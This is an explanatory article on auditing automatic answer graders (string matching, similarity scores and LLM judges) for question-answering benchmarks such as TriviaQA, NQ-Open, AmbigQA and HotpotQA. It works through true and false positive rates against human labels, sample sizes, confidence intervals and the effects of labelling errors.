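# Auditing Answer Graders on Question-Answering Benchmarks: True and False Positive Rates Against Human Labels

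## Graders, reference answers and the two-by-two table

A question-answering benchmark is a fixed set of questions with known answers, and researchers use it to measure how often a language model answers correctly. Multiple-choice benchmarks are trivial to score because the model either picks the correct option or doesn't. Many other benchmarks let the model under test, the answering model, reply in its own words, which makes it harder to decide whether an answer is correct. Checking thousands of answers by hand is slow and expensive, so researchers usually use a grader, which is any automatic method that returns a verdict of correct or incorrect. The grader may be a few lines of code that compare strings, a similarity score with a cut-off, or a second language model that judges the answer.

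Graders make mistakes that affect benchmark scores. A grader that rejects a quarter of all correct answers makes models look worse than they are, and one that accepts fluent but wrong answers inflates the scores of models that write them. An audit measures these errors by having people label a sample of answers as correct or incorrect, running the grader on the same sample, and counting the agreements and disagreements.

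Free-form answers are hard to grade because the same fact can be worded in many ways. *Evaluating Open-Domain Question Answering in the Era of Large Language Models* (Kamalloo, Dziri and colleagues, 2023) gives the example "when was the 50th star added to the united states flag?", to which both "1960" and "July 4, 1960" are good answers. "4 July 1960" is also correct, as is a full sentence such as "The 50th star, for Hawaii, first flew on July 4, 1960." "July 4, 1959" is wrong, although it looks much more like "July 4, 1960" than the full sentence does. A model might also answer "August 21, 1959, not July 4, 1960", confusing the date the star was added with the date Hawaii became a state, which is wrong even though it contains the right date. A person can grade these six answers in seconds, but a program has only the text and whatever list of acceptable answers the benchmark supplies.

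### Four benchmarks and their reference answers

The entries on such a list are called reference answers. The number per question depends on how the benchmark was built, and it varies considerably across TriviaQA, NQ-Open, AmbigQA and HotpotQA.

TriviaQA has the longest lists of accepted answers. Joshi, Choi and colleagues (2017), in *TriviaQA*, gathered 95,956 question-answer pairs from 14 trivia and quiz-league websites. In a sample of 200 answers, about 93% were titles of Wikipedia articles, and for such answers the researchers also accept Wikipedia's recorded aliases. Numbers and free-text phrases have a single reference. *Multi-Mention Learning for Reading Comprehension with Neural Cascades* (2017) reports an average of 16 aliases per answer entity; Si, Zhao and Boyd-Graber (2021), in *What's in a Name?*, count about 14 accepted strings per question with the aliases and one without.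 When Si and colleagues graded the same TriviaQA answers from one system against the full list instead of the single reference, its score rose from 49.9% to 54.7%.

NQ-Open is drawn from Natural Questions, a dataset of questions that people typed into Google, with answers that annotators found in Wikipedia. Lee, Chang and Toutanova (2019), in *Latent Retrieval for Weakly Supervised Open Domain Question Answering*, kept the questions with answers of at most five tokens (roughly, words) and removed the Wikipedia pages, so that a system has to find or know the answer itself. The test set has 3,610 questions. Si and colleagues count 1.74 reference answers per question, which mostly record how different annotators marked the same passage. One might highlight "Lenin" and another "Chairman Lenin", but the annotators weren't trying to list every name for an answer.

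People who type a query do not yet know the answer, and their questions often allow more than one. For *AmbigQA*, Min, Michael and colleagues (2020) had crowd workers search Wikipedia for every plausible answer to 14,042 questions from NQ-Open. More than half of the questions in the development and test sets had several. For example, "When did harry potter and the sorcerer's stone movie come out?" could refer to the film's London premiere on 4 November 2001 or its release in cinemas on 16 November. For each reading, workers wrote a separate version of the question and a set of acceptable strings for its answer. AmbigQA's references therefore include both distinct answers, 2.1 per question on average, and different wordings of each.

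Min and colleagues examined 100 questions and found that 39% were ambiguous because they didn't specify which event they meant. For example, a question about the wedding of two *Grey's Anatomy* characters could refer to their informal marriage in season 5 or their legal one in season 7. For another 13%, the answer depended on when the question was asked, as with the release date of "the new family guy season". A grader whose list of reference answers includes only one of the dates or seasons will reject an answer that is correct under the other reading.

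For *HotpotQA*, Yang, Qi and colleagues (2018) showed crowd workers pairs of Wikipedia paragraphs, asked for questions that take both paragraphs to answer, and collected 112,779 questions. One question asks for the former band of the Mother Love Bone member who died just before the release of the album "Apple". The first paragraph identifies him as Andrew Wood, and the second links him to the band Malfunkshun. Other questions compare two things, and some of these take a yes or no answer ("Are Iron Maiden and AC/DC from the same country?"). *QAScore* (2022), a paper on evaluating machine-written questions, describes each question as having exactly one reference, either a stretch of text from the passages or yes/no. A grader that compares text has the least text to match against here, because the reference is a single string with no aliases.

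### How the graders work

Exact match accepts an answer only if it equals one of the reference answers. The code first normalises both strings, typically by lowercasing them and removing punctuation and articles. This lets "beatles" match "The Beatles", but it handles few other differences in wording.

Contains match accepts an answer if a reference appears anywhere inside it. Badshah and Sajjad (2025), in *DAFE*, adopted this rule because language models tend to write sentences where older systems produced a bare name or date. They still call it exact match, as several other papers do, so a reader has to check which rule produced an "exact match" score.

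Token F1 gives partial credit. It treats the answer and the reference as bags of words, ignores their order, and combines two fractions: the share of the answer's words that occur in the reference, and the share of the reference's words that occur in the answer. Srivastava and Memon (2024), in *Towards Robust Evaluation*, define these as precision and recall, and F1 as their harmonic mean, which works out to

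F1 = 2 × (shared words) / (words in the answer + words in the reference).

If a question has several references, the highest score counts. Here is how the three rules treat the six answers about the flag when the only reference is "July 4, 1960":

| Answer | Truly correct? | Exact match | Contains match | Token F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 4, 1960 | yes | accepts | accepts | 1.00 |
| 4 July 1960 | yes | rejects | rejects | 1.00 |
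| 1960 | yes | rejects | rejects | 0.50 |
| The 50th star, for Hawaii, first flew on July 4, 1960. | yes | rejects | accepts | 0.46 |
| July 4, 1959 | no | rejects | rejects | 0.67 |
| August 21, 1959, not July 4, 1960 | no | rejects | accepts | 0.60 |

Exact match rejects three of the four correct answers. Contains match accepts the full sentence that exact match rejected, but it also accepts the answer that explicitly denies the right date. Token F1 handles the reordered date, but it scores both wrong answers above two of the correct ones, so no cut-off can separate right from wrong.

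All three rules depend on shared words, but "atomic bomb" and "nuclear weapon", an example from Badshah and Sajjad, have none. BERTScore tries to solve this problem with BERT, a language model that turns each word into a vector of numbers that reflects its context. The method computes how similar every word of the answer is to every word of the reference, pairs each word with its closest counterpart in the other text, and averages the similarities. The result is a number between −1 and 1, and someone must choose a threshold to turn it into a verdict (Badshah and Sajjad use 0.5). Srivastava and Memon point out that a similarity score is relative and cannot establish whether an answer is true. For example, "July 4, 1959" is close to "July 4, 1960" in both spelling and meaning, so an answer with the wrong year can still score high.

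An LLM judge is a language model that receives the question, the reference and the answer, and is asked to decide whether the answer is correct. Kamalloo and colleagues used a very short prompt. It gives the question "what was the city of Beijing previously known as?", the reference "Peking" and the candidate "Jicheng", and then asks whether the candidate is correct. Jicheng is another old name for the city, so the candidate is correct, but a judge can only determine this using knowledge that neither string contains. More often the judge only has to recognize that two different wordings mean the same thing. Ho, Boudin and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-as-a-Judge*, show a HotpotQA-style case with the reference "EPA" and the answer "Environmental Protection Agency (EPA)". Exact match rejects the answer and token F1 is 0.4, but the LLM judge accepts it. Judges can also work without a reference,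 using what the model learned in training, though Srivastava and Memon expect more reliable verdicts with one. The phrasing of the prompt also affects the verdicts.

### Reference answers and gold labels

Papers use the word "gold" for two different things, and confusing them causes errors in an audit. A reference answer, which many papers call a gold answer, is attached to a question before any model attempts it. A gold label is a human verdict of correct or incorrect on one answer from one model, usually decided by a majority vote of several annotators. The auditor checks the grader's verdicts against these labels.

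A reference answer and a gold label can conflict. For "what is the largest ethnic group in Mexico today?", the reference in NQ-Open is "K'iche", which Kamalloo and colleagues identify as a mistake; the right answer is "Mestizos". A model that replies "Mestizos" should get the gold label "correct" even though it contradicts the reference. Exact match will reject the reply, and anyone who treated the reference as the truth would count that rejection as correct grading.

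Annotators do not always work independently of the references, either. Badshah and Sajjad showed three graduate students the reference and had them vote on whether each answer aligned with it. Kamalloo and colleagues gave their annotators only the question and the answer, and let them use a search engine. Labels made with the reference in view are quicker to produce, but they probably repeat some of the references' errors.

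### The two-by-two table

Suppose an auditor has 100 answers from one model. The gold labels mark 60 of them as correct and 40 as incorrect. The grader accepts 48 of the correct answers and 6 of the incorrect ones. Every answer then falls into one of four cells:

| | Grader accepts | Grader rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truly correct | 48 true positives (TP) | 12 false negatives (FN) | 60 |
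| Truly incorrect | 6 false positives (FP) | 34 true negatives (TN) | 40 |
| Total | 54 | 46 | 100 |

"Positive" means the grader accepted the answer, and "true" means the gold label agrees with the grader. A false negative is a correct answer that the grader rejected, like "4 July 1960" under exact match, and a false positive is a wrong answer that it accepted. The true positive rate is the share of correct answers that the grader accepted, and the false positive rate is the share of wrong answers that it accepted.

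| Rate | Formula | In the example | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| True positive rate (TPR), also sensitivity or recall | TP / (TP + FN) | 48/60 = 80% | share of correct answers that the grader accepts |
| False negative rate (FNR) | FN / (TP + FN) | 12/60 = 20% | share of correct answers that the grader rejects |
| False positive rate (FPR) | FP / (FP + TN) | 6/40 = 15% | share of incorrect answers that the grader accepts |
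| True negative rate (TNR), also specificity | TN / (FP + TN) | 34/40 = 85% | share of incorrect answers that the grader rejects |
| Precision | TP / (TP + FP) | 48/54 = 89% | share of accepted answers that are truly correct |

TPR and FNR add up to 100%, and so do FPR and TNR, so an auditor who reports TPR and FPR has given all four rates. The precision and recall in this table are calculated from verdicts on whole answers, unlike the word-level precision and recall used to compute token F1.

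Most confusion about these figures comes from the denominator. The 6 false positives are 15% of the 40 incorrect answers, which is the false positive rate, and 6% of all 100 answers, which is only a cell share. The cell share changes with the base rate, the proportion of answers that are truly correct. If a model answered every question correctly, its false-positive share would be zero even with a grader that accepted every answer.

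Precision also depends on the base rate. If a weaker model gets only 20 of 100 answers right and the grader's TPR and FPR stay at 80% and 15%, the grader accepts 16 correct answers and 12 incorrect ones, and precision falls from 89% to 57%. The benchmark score, which is the share of answers the grader accepts, is too low for the stronger model (54% instead of 60%) and too high for the weaker one (28% instead of 20%), so a true gap of 40 points shrinks to 26. Predicting these errors requires both rates separately, but papers more often report single figures that combine them, such as accuracy or Cohen's kappa.

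### How hand-labelling exposed the problem

Voorhees and Tice noted in 2000 that string matching misses correct answers. *NeurIPS 2020 EfficientQA Competition* (Min, Boyd-Graber and colleagues, 2021) showed more clearly how large this problem is. Systems in the contest answered new Google queries of the NQ-Open type, and their predictions were scored by exact match against up to five references per question, then by three human raters each. On the strictest reading of "correct", most systems' accuracy was 17 to 25% higher in relative terms under human rating. The order of two of the smaller systems also reversed, from 33.4% and 32.1% by exact match to 39.4% and 42.2% by human rating. The researchers also examined 50 questions where raters had judged a non-matching prediction definitely correct, and in 60% of these the prediction meant the same as the reference.

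Kamalloo and colleagues repeated the exercise in 2023 with language models among the systems. They drew 301 questions at random from the NQ-Open test set and collected answers from 12 systems. Ten combined a search component with a model that reads the retrieved passages. The other two were OpenAI's language model InstructGPT answering from memory, once with no examples in its prompt ("zero-shot") and once with 64 ("few-shot"). That gave 1,490 distinct question-answer pairs. Two of the researchers labelled every pair without knowing which system had produced the answer or whether it was a reference answer. They disagreed on 202 pairs, which a third annotator settled.

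Exact match understated accuracy by about 24 percentage points on average compared with these labels. The gap was 13 to 22 points for the search-based systems and 59 points for zero-shot InstructGPT, which scored 12.6% under exact match and 71.4% under human annotation. Because the error was largest for the models that answer in sentences, it also changed the ranking. Few-shot InstructGPT was second from the bottom under exact match, with 33.9%, but first under human annotation, with 75.8%. The rank correlation between exact match and the human verdicts was only 0.23, where 1 means an identical order.

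The annotators accepted 493 answers that did not exactly match any reference. Kamalloo and colleagues sorted these by cause and found that 50.3% were semantically equivalent to a reference, such as "B. R. Ambedkar" for "Bhimrao Ramji Ambedkar", or a whole sentence about Michael Jordan's return in 1995 where the reference was "1995". Another 20.6% answered questions with an open-ended list of answers, 15.0% differed from the reference in granularity, such as a year against a full date, and 14% involved ambiguous questions or wrong references. Most of these false negatives therefore occurred because the answer key omitted acceptable answers, and had little to do with difficulty in deciding what counts as true.

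The same study has early evidence on the opposite error, accepting incorrect answers. The annotators rejected 86 of zero-shot InstructGPT's answers, 47 of which contained claims that they could not trace to any source. As the judge, InstructGPT accepted 30 of those 47, and GPT-4 accepted 9. Kamalloo and colleagues report InstructGPT's 30 acceptances as an error of about 10% over the 301 questions, which is a cell share. InstructGPT therefore accepted at least 30 of the 86 incorrect answers, a false positive rate of at least about 35%. The researchers concluded in 2023 that nothing could yet replace human evaluation.

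Later judges have done better. Ho and colleagues compared graders with human verdicts on 1,288 answers from eight models, across HotpotQA and three other reading-comprehension datasets. The average correlation with the human verdicts was 0.22 for exact match, 0.40 for token F1, 0.65 for a judge built on Mistral 7B and 0.85 for one built on the much larger open model Qwen 2.5 72B. These results leave little doubt that a good judge beats string matching on short factual answers. But a correlation combines the two kinds of error, so we can't tell from 0.85 alone whether the judge's remaining mistakes are correct answers it rejected or wrong answers it accepted.

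## Collecting answers and labelling them correct or incorrect

An auditor needs a set of answers with gold labels to identify when a grader has rejected a correct answer or accepted a wrong one. Researchers have built such sets in different ways, and the benchmarks discussed here use four of them.

Badshah and Sajjad drew 300 questions at random from each of AmbigQA, NQ-Open, HotpotQA, TriviaQA and FreshQA, which includes questions about fast-changing facts. Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Open-QA Evaluation*, built the largest set, EVOUNA, from most of the NQ-Open test questions and part of TriviaQA. Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues (2024), in *Judging the Judges*, asked nine models the same 400 TriviaQA questions. Ilia and Aziz (2026), in *A Tale of Two Error Categories*, labelled only 100 answers per setting, with four small models and three groups of questions.

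| Study | Questions | Answering models | Labelled answers | Labels per answer | Annotator agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Badshah and Sajjad | 300 per dataset | 5 | 7,500 | 3 | Fleiss' kappa 0.89 to 1.00 without FreshQA, except for one 0.46 |
| Wang and colleagues | 3,020 NQ-Open, 1,938 TriviaQA | 5 | 24,790 | 1, plus a second on 500 per model and dataset | Cohen's kappa 0.86 to 0.92 (NQ-Open), 0.97 to 1.00 (TriviaQA) |
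| Thakur and colleagues | 400 TriviaQA | 9 | 3,600 | 1, after a trial with 3 on 1,200 answers | Scott's pi 0.96 |
| Ilia and Aziz | 100 TriviaQA, 200 AmbigQA | 4 | 1,200 | 1, plus a second on 200 | Cohen's kappa 0.88 (TriviaQA), 0.75 (ambiguous AmbigQA) |

Every measure in the last column corrects for chance agreement. A value of 1 means that annotators always agree, and 0 means that they agree no more often than they would by chance.

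### Choosing the models and questions

The answering models should resemble the ones the benchmark will score and should receive the same prompt. Thakur and colleagues showed their models five questions with short answers and told the chat models to be concise. Wang and colleagues entered only the question, which led chat systems to give much longer replies. Answer length strongly affects string matching, so rates measured on short answers may not hold for long ones.

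An audit should also clean answers the same way they are cleaned when the grader is in normal use. Wang and colleagues removed source references from Bing Chat's answers, along with closing offers to say more about the topic, because a judge might respond to the offer instead of giving a verdict. That is reasonable, but the resulting rates apply only to graders that receive answers cleaned the same way.

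Answers are worth saving exactly as the model gave them, because they may be impossible to reproduce. Wang and colleagues collected theirs in April 2023, partly through public web pages, and note that frequent model updates rule out full reproduction. All four sets come from models that are now dated. Even Ilia and Aziz used Llama 3.1, Llama 3.2 and Qwen 2.5, which are from 2024. Stronger models give fewer wrong answers, and those may be harder to spot, so an auditor grading a current model probably needs new labels.

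Random sampling is the safest way to choose questions because the results then apply to the whole benchmark. If some questions are filtered out, the results apply only to the kind that remain. Wang and colleagues removed questions whose answers change over time ("Who is the current US president?") or whose reference answer was evidently wrong. This cut NQ-Open by 16%, from 3,610 questions to 3,020, but removed only 3% of the TriviaQA sample. If the grader is then run on all 3,610 NQ-Open questions, its accuracy is untested on about a sixth of them, and these are probably harder to grade.

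An alternative is to keep the difficult questions and sample them as a separate group. Ilia and Aziz took 100 ambiguous and 100 unambiguous questions from AmbigQA, which lets them report results for each group.

### What annotators see and the rules they follow

Badshah and Sajjad hid the name of the answering model from their annotators so that its reputation could not influence the labels. Annotators also shouldn't see the grader's verdict, since it could influence them too.

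It is harder to decide whether labellers should see the references, because that changes what "correct" means. One EVOUNA question asks where the greasers live in *The Outsiders*, and the reference is "Tulsa, Oklahoma". GPT-3.5 answered that they live in a poor part of town called the East Side, and the gold label is "incorrect". Bing Chat's answer mentions Tulsa and then also puts them on the East Side, and its label is "correct". A labeller who knew the novel and had no reference might well have accepted both.

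The written rules have to cover several kinds of borderline answer, starting with partial ones. Thakur and colleagues told annotators to mark "December" incorrect if the reference is "December 20". Badshah and Sajjad also rejected answers that omit essential information. Under either rule, "1960" is an incorrect answer to the question about the 50th star if the reference is "July 4, 1960", but Kamalloo and colleagues treated it as correct. Exact match rejects "1960", which counts as a false negative under the lenient rule and a true negative under the strict one. The choice of rule can therefore change a grader's TPR even when its verdicts stay the same.

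Labels also depend on how annotators treat extra detail. The answer "July 4, 1960, the day Hawaii became a state" gives the right date but adds a false claim. Badshah and Sajjad and Thakur and colleagues accepted additional information only if it introduced no errors, so both groups would label this answer incorrect. Ilia and Aziz told annotators that they need not verify additional claims unless these were nonsensical enough to undermine the whole response, so under their rule the answer is correct. The difference matters more for models that write long answers, since each extra sentence may contain an error.

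Ilia and Aziz also required a correct response to contain at least one of the reference answers. Read literally, this is close to the contains match rule, and labels made that way would make contains match look more accurate in an audit than it is. Annotators presumably accepted paraphrases of the reference, but it would be better to state in the guidelines that paraphrases count.

Ilia and Aziz label refusals such as "I don't know" incorrect, as they do nonsense. Wang and colleagues also kept refusals in the data as answers. A refusal then counts the same towards the FPR as a confident wrong answer, even though a grader may handle the two quite differently. If annotators tag refusals separately, the auditor can calculate the FPR with and without them.

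Answers are hardest to label when the reference is wrong. Wang and colleagues excluded severe errors but kept some references with factual mistakes and labelled answers against them. Badshah and Sajjad let annotators search the internet, but the reference was the primary basis for the decision. Under either policy, annotators could label "Mestizos" incorrect for the question about Mexico's largest ethnic group, even though it is the right answer. An LLM judge that accepted it would then be counted as giving a false positive.

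Auditors can legitimately use labels like these to measure whether a grader applies the answer key as intended, but not whether it recognizes true answers. To measure both, an auditor can ask annotators to flag any answer that seems true but conflicts with the key, and then research only the flagged answers.

### Agreement and disputes

The simplest way to settle disputes is to have three people label every answer and take the majority, as Badshah and Sajjad did, which took 22,500 individual labels. Thakur and colleagues started with three annotators on 1,200 answers, found that the annotators almost always agreed, and used one per answer after that. Annotators could also mark an answer "maybe correct" or "maybe incorrect" to send it for further review.

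Short trivia answers are quick to label. Thakur and colleagues estimate ten hours of human work for their main evaluation of 3,600 answers, or about ten seconds each. The trial with three annotators took another nine hours. Their total was about 75 hours, mostly because of earlier trials they did not report, so a realistic time budget should include revising the rules.

Agreement figures need some care. Cohen's kappa for two annotators, Fleiss' kappa for three or more and Scott's pi all have the form

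(observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

and differ in how they estimate chance agreement. Thakur and colleagues compared each annotator with the majority vote, which includes that annotator's own vote. The average agreement of 98.5% therefore looks a little better than it is. It works out to about 97% between any two annotators, which is still very good.

Badshah and Sajjad's annotators agreed unanimously on 92% of DeepSeek-V3's answers to NQ-Open and 90% of its answers to TriviaQA, but kappa was 0.89 for NQ-Open and only 0.46 for TriviaQA. Badshah and Sajjad attribute this to the "kappa paradox". Because 94% of the TriviaQA answers were correct, annotators would agree most of the time even if they labelled carelessly, and kappa counts only agreement beyond what is expected by chance.

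That explanation is correct, but the low kappa also points to a real problem. The annotators labelled only 17 of the 300 TriviaQA answers "incorrect", and the published figures imply that 11 of those 17 labels came from a two-to-one vote. Because the annotators disagreed on most of these answers, any FPR computed on them will be unreliable, however high the overall agreement is.

Agreement also depends on the benchmark. In EVOUNA, it was higher on TriviaQA than on NQ-Open. Ilia and Aziz found higher agreement on TriviaQA than on ambiguous AmbigQA questions. Their kappa of 0.75 could mean that two annotators disagreed on as many as 12 of 100 answers. One label per answer seems defensible on TriviaQA, but for ambiguous questions it would be safer to collect two labels and have a third person break ties.

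### How many wrong answers an audit needs

The FPR is estimated only from incorrect answers, so the precision of the estimate depends on how many of them a labelled set contains, rather than on its total size. By majority vote, Llama 3.1 70B answered 284 of the 300 TriviaQA questions correctly in Badshah and Sajjad's set, which leaves 16 incorrect answers. Mistral 7B answered 120 of 300 HotpotQA questions correctly, which leaves 180. The labelling effort was the same, but the second set has about eleven times as many answers for estimating the FPR.

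The scores and kappas that Badshah and Sajjad report imply that DeepSeek-V3, acting as the judge, accepted 3 of Llama's 16 wrong answers. This is an FPR of 19%, but one verdict more or less would move it by 6 points. A confidence interval expresses this uncertainty as a range of true rates that are reasonably compatible with the count. The textbook formula for a proportion works badly with so few cases and gives a range from slightly below zero to 38%. The Wilson interval is more reliable:

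[p + z²/2n ± z √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

Here n is the number of incorrect answers, p is the share that the grader accepted, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. With n = 16 and p = 3/16, the interval runs from about 7% to 43%, so the judge could be fairly strict or could accept two wrong answers in five. The TPR is much more certain. The judge accepted 261 of the 284 correct answers, or 92%, with an interval from 88% to 95%.

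The auditor can decide how wide an interval is tolerable, then calculate the sample size needed to achieve it. The table assumes that the grader accepts 10% of the wrong answers.

| Wrong answers | 95% interval for the FPR | Answers to label at a 90% base rate | Answers to label at a 60% base rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 3% to 30% | 200 | 50 |
| 50 | 4% to 21% | 500 | 125 |
| 100 | 6% to 17% | 1,000 | 250 |
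| 200 | 7% to 15% | 2,000 | 500 |
| 400 | 7% to 13% | 4,000 | 1,000 |

The number of answers to label is the number of wrong answers needed divided by one minus the base rate. Labelling about 50 answers first gives a rough estimate of the base rate. EVOUNA has more than enough wrong answers even from its strongest models. GPT-4's TriviaQA answers, for example, include about 190 wrong ones. Thakur and colleagues' set has only 34 wrong answers from GPT-4 Turbo.

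Ilia and Aziz argue that a relatively small number of labels is enough to tell good graders from bad ones. That is plausible for the measure they used, F1, which combines precision and recall and doesn't count correctly rejected answers. But if a model gets 85 of 100 questions right, the FPR is calculated from only the 15 incorrect answers, and the interval is about as wide as in the example above.

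Pooling answers from several models helps, but less than the number of answers suggests. The nine models in Thakur and colleagues' set gave 1,089 wrong answers, but all to the same 400 questions. If several models make the same mistake, a grader that accepts it once will probably accept it every time, so the answers are not independent tests. Bootstrapping by question gives a better interval. Each round draws 400 questions at random with replacement, includes all nine answers to each, and recalculates the FPR. After a thousand or more rounds, the middle 95% of the results is the interval. Pooling can also hide differences between models, so it makes sense to report the grader's FPR for each model too.

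Thakur and colleagues similarly checked their sample size by recalculating Scott's pi on five random subsets of 300 questions. The standard deviation was at most 0.013 for every grader except exact match. But subsets of 300 drawn from the same 400 questions overlap heavily, so they vary less than fresh samples would. By standard sampling theory, the actual uncertainty is roughly 1.7 times this spread. Scott's pi also measures only overall agreement, which can be stable when the FPR is not.

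### Oversampling wrong answers

When wrong answers are rare, an auditor may want to include more of them than a random sample would. This leaves the TPR and FPR unchanged as long as the extra wrong answers are typical ones, but it changes accuracy and precision. Suppose a grader has a TPR of 95% and an FPR of 20%:

| | Random sample: 900 correct, 100 wrong | Balanced sample: 500 correct, 500 wrong |
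|---|---|---|
| True positives | 855 | 475 |
| False positives | 20 | 100 |
| TPR | 95% | 95% |
| FPR | 20% | 20% |
| Accuracy | 93.5% | 87.5% |
| Precision | 97.7% | 82.6% |

The figures in the last column for accuracy and precision describe an artificial mix that the grader will never meet on the benchmark. To recover the real ones, the auditor combines the two rates with the true base rate b:

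accuracy = b × TPR + (1 − b) × (1 − FPR)

precision = b × TPR / [b × TPR + (1 − b) × FPR]

With b = 0.9, these give 93.5% and 97.7% again.

Wrong answers are hard to find before anyone has labelled them. Adding weaker answering models can help, but their mistakes may be cruder than those of the models the benchmark is meant to score, and easier for a grader to catch. Another option is to select answers using an easily computed signal of which ones are likely to be wrong, which requires weighting the selected answers.

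For example, suppose contains match rejects 300 of 1,000 answers and accepts 700. The auditor labels all 300 rejected answers and a random 100 of the accepted ones. Among the rejected answers, annotators find 90 wrong ones, of which an LLM judge accepts 9. Among the 100 accepted answers, they find 2 wrong ones, and the judge accepts both. Each label in the second group stands for seven answers, so its counts are multiplied by seven, and the estimated FPR is (9 + 14)/(90 + 14), or 22%. Without this weighting, the estimate would be 11/92, or 12%.

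The auditor has labelled 400 answers instead of 1,000, but the estimate now depends heavily on two of them. The Wilson formula does not apply to weighted counts, so the auditor can measure the uncertainty with a bootstrap that resamples each group separately. The auditor also needs labels for some answers from both groups. If annotators only look at answers that the simple rule rejects, they will never find wrong answers that contain the reference, which are the ones a judge might wrongly accept.

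### What labelling mistakes do to the rates

Human labels contain mistakes, and a small share of them can badly distort the FPR. Consider 1,000 answers with a base rate of 90% and a good grader with a TPR of 95% and an FPR of 5%. Annotators mislabel 2% of all answers at random:

| | Number | Grader accepts |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers with the label "incorrect" | 98 | 4.9 |
| Correct answers with the label "incorrect" | 18 | 17.1 |
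| All answers with the label "incorrect" | 116 | 22.0 |

The apparent FPR is 22/116, or about 19%, almost four times the true figure. Most of the apparent false positives are mislabelled correct answers that the grader rightly accepted. The TPR barely changes, from 95% to 94.8%, because only 2 of the 884 answers labelled "correct" are wrong. The FPR rises so much because the classes are imbalanced. At a base rate of 50%, the same labelling error rate would raise it only to 6.8%.

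An error rate of 2% is realistic for human labels. In EVOUNA, a second annotator agreed with 95.5% to 96.8% of the original NQ-Open labels, depending on the answering model. If the two annotators made mistakes independently and at the same rate, each was wrong on about 2% of answers.

Majority voting removes most random mistakes. If three annotators each err independently on 2% of answers, the majority is wrong on only about 0.1%, and the apparent FPR in the example falls from 19% to 6%. But real mistakes aren't fully independent. Annotators who see the same wrong reference answer will tend to make the same mistake, and voting can't correct it.

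A remedy that takes less work is to have someone else review every answer labelled "incorrect", without seeing the grader's verdict. In the example, this means 116 reviews instead of 1,000, and it would find the 18 mislabelled answers that cause nearly all of the distortion. Reviewing only the cases where the grader and the label disagree takes even less work and finds most random slips. However, it misses any mistake that the annotator and the grader share, such as accepting a plausible wrong date, and these shared mistakes make the grader look better than it is.

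### Estimating the rates from few and uncertain labels

Ilia and Aziz use a Bayesian model to handle both small samples and doubtful labels. It treats each gold label, which may be wrong, as evidence about whether an answer is correct.

The model gives each answer an unknown probability θ of being correct. Its starting assumption about θ is a Beta distribution, a standard way to describe uncertainty about a number between 0 and 1. The distribution's two parameters are 0.5 plus the number of annotators who said "correct" and 0.5 plus the number who said "incorrect". The average of θ is 0.75 after one "correct" vote, 0.83 after two, and 0.5 when two annotators disagree.

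Each grader has two unknown quantities of its own, its sensitivity (the TPR) and its specificity (one minus the FPR). Before seeing any verdicts, the model treats every value from 0 to 1 as equally likely for both. The probability that a grader accepts a given answer is then

θ × sensitivity + (1 − θ) × (1 − specificity)

The first term covers the case where the answer is correct and the grader accepts it, and the second covers the case where the answer is wrong and the grader accepts it. A sampling algorithm draws many combinations of values in proportion to how well they fit the verdicts and the starting assumptions. The spread of the draws for a grader's specificity shows how uncertain its FPR is. The model also allows answers to have different numbers of labels, so it can be used when a second annotator labels only part of the set.

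This approach can't make up for a shortage of wrong answers. If the labels in the 3-of-16 example were certain, the same flat assumption about specificity would give an average FPR of 22% and a 95% interval from 7% to 43%, almost the same as the Wilson interval. Doubt about the labels would normally widen the interval.

The model also assumes that graders' verdicts are independent once θ is fixed. This is doubtful when the graders include several word-overlap scores, some of them the same score with different cut-offs, because these tend to misgrade the same answers. Since the verdicts also influence the estimates of θ, a group of similar graders could bias the model towards their shared mistakes.

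In their description of the model, Ilia and Aziz use TPR and FPR to mean the shares of all answers that are true positives and false positives. Their TPR, for example, is sensitivity multiplied by θ, the base rate of correct answers. For a grader with a true TPR of 95% and FPR of 5% at a base rate of 90%, their formulas give 85.5% and 0.5%. Their F1 scores are still right, because F1 is the same whether it is calculated from shares or from counts. An auditor who wants the true rates can use the model's estimates of sensitivity and of one minus specificity.

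## Running the graders and turning their output into verdicts

Once the answers have gold labels, the auditor runs the grader on them. A name like "exact match" or "LLM judge" doesn't fully specify a grader. Someone still has to decide how to clean the text, where to set a cutoff, how to word a prompt and what to do when a judge returns no usable verdict. Each of these choices can change the TPR and FPR, so an audit's results hold only for the configuration the auditor ran.

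### Matching rules

Ilia and Aziz only lowercased the strings and stripped the surrounding spaces before testing for an exact match, so a missing article or an extra full stop would cause a rejection. Fuller normalisation avoids this, but it can also erase real differences, as when code that deletes all punctuation turns "1.5" into "15". Badshah and Sajjad found that contains match very rarely accepted a wrong answer, and they traced some of these errors to cleaning that had removed an important distinction.

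The choice between exact and contains match depends mainly on answer length. Wang and colleagues used exact match for their search-based system, which gives short answers, and contains match for the four language models. That is sensible, but it means their "lexical matching" results come from two different graders.

Contains match needs extra care when references are short. Some HotpotQA questions have the reference "no", which also appears inside "know" and "north". Requiring whole-word matches helps, but would still accept "There is no doubt that both bands are from the same country" as a match for "no". A separate rule for yes/no questions is safer.

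Another approach is to have the answering model end with a fixed phrase, then extract whatever follows it. Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues (2026), in *BERT-as-a-Judge*, tested this on 36 models, telling each to finish with "Final answer:" and the answer. On four reading-comprehension datasets, including HotpotQA, this method understated the accuracy of the small model Llama 3 1B by 24 points. About 18 of those points came from replies in which the code found nothing to extract. Gemma 3 27B almost always followed the format, but the method still understated its accuracy by 29 points because the extracted text did not match the reference closely enough, often due to wordiness.

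Rahnamoun and Shamsfard, in *Multi-Layered Evaluation Using a Fusion of Metrics and LLMs as Judges*, summarised long answers before scoring them, which improved both string matching and similarity scores. The summariser is then part of the grader, so the audit has to include it. If a summary drops a false detail, the grader could mark a wrong answer as correct.

### Similarity scores and the cutoff

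With a similarity score, the grader accepts every answer that scores at or above the cutoff. Lowering the cutoff can only add accepted answers, so the TPR and FPR either rise or stay the same. The six answers about the 50th star, with their token F1 scores, show how this works:

| Cutoff | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | TPR | FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 2 of 4 | 0 of 2 | 50% | 0% |
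| 0.65 | 2 of 4 | 1 of 2 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.60 | 2 of 4 | 2 of 2 | 50% | 100% |
| 0.50 | 3 of 4 | 2 of 2 | 75% | 100% |
| 0.45 | 4 of 4 | 2 of 2 | 100% | 100% |

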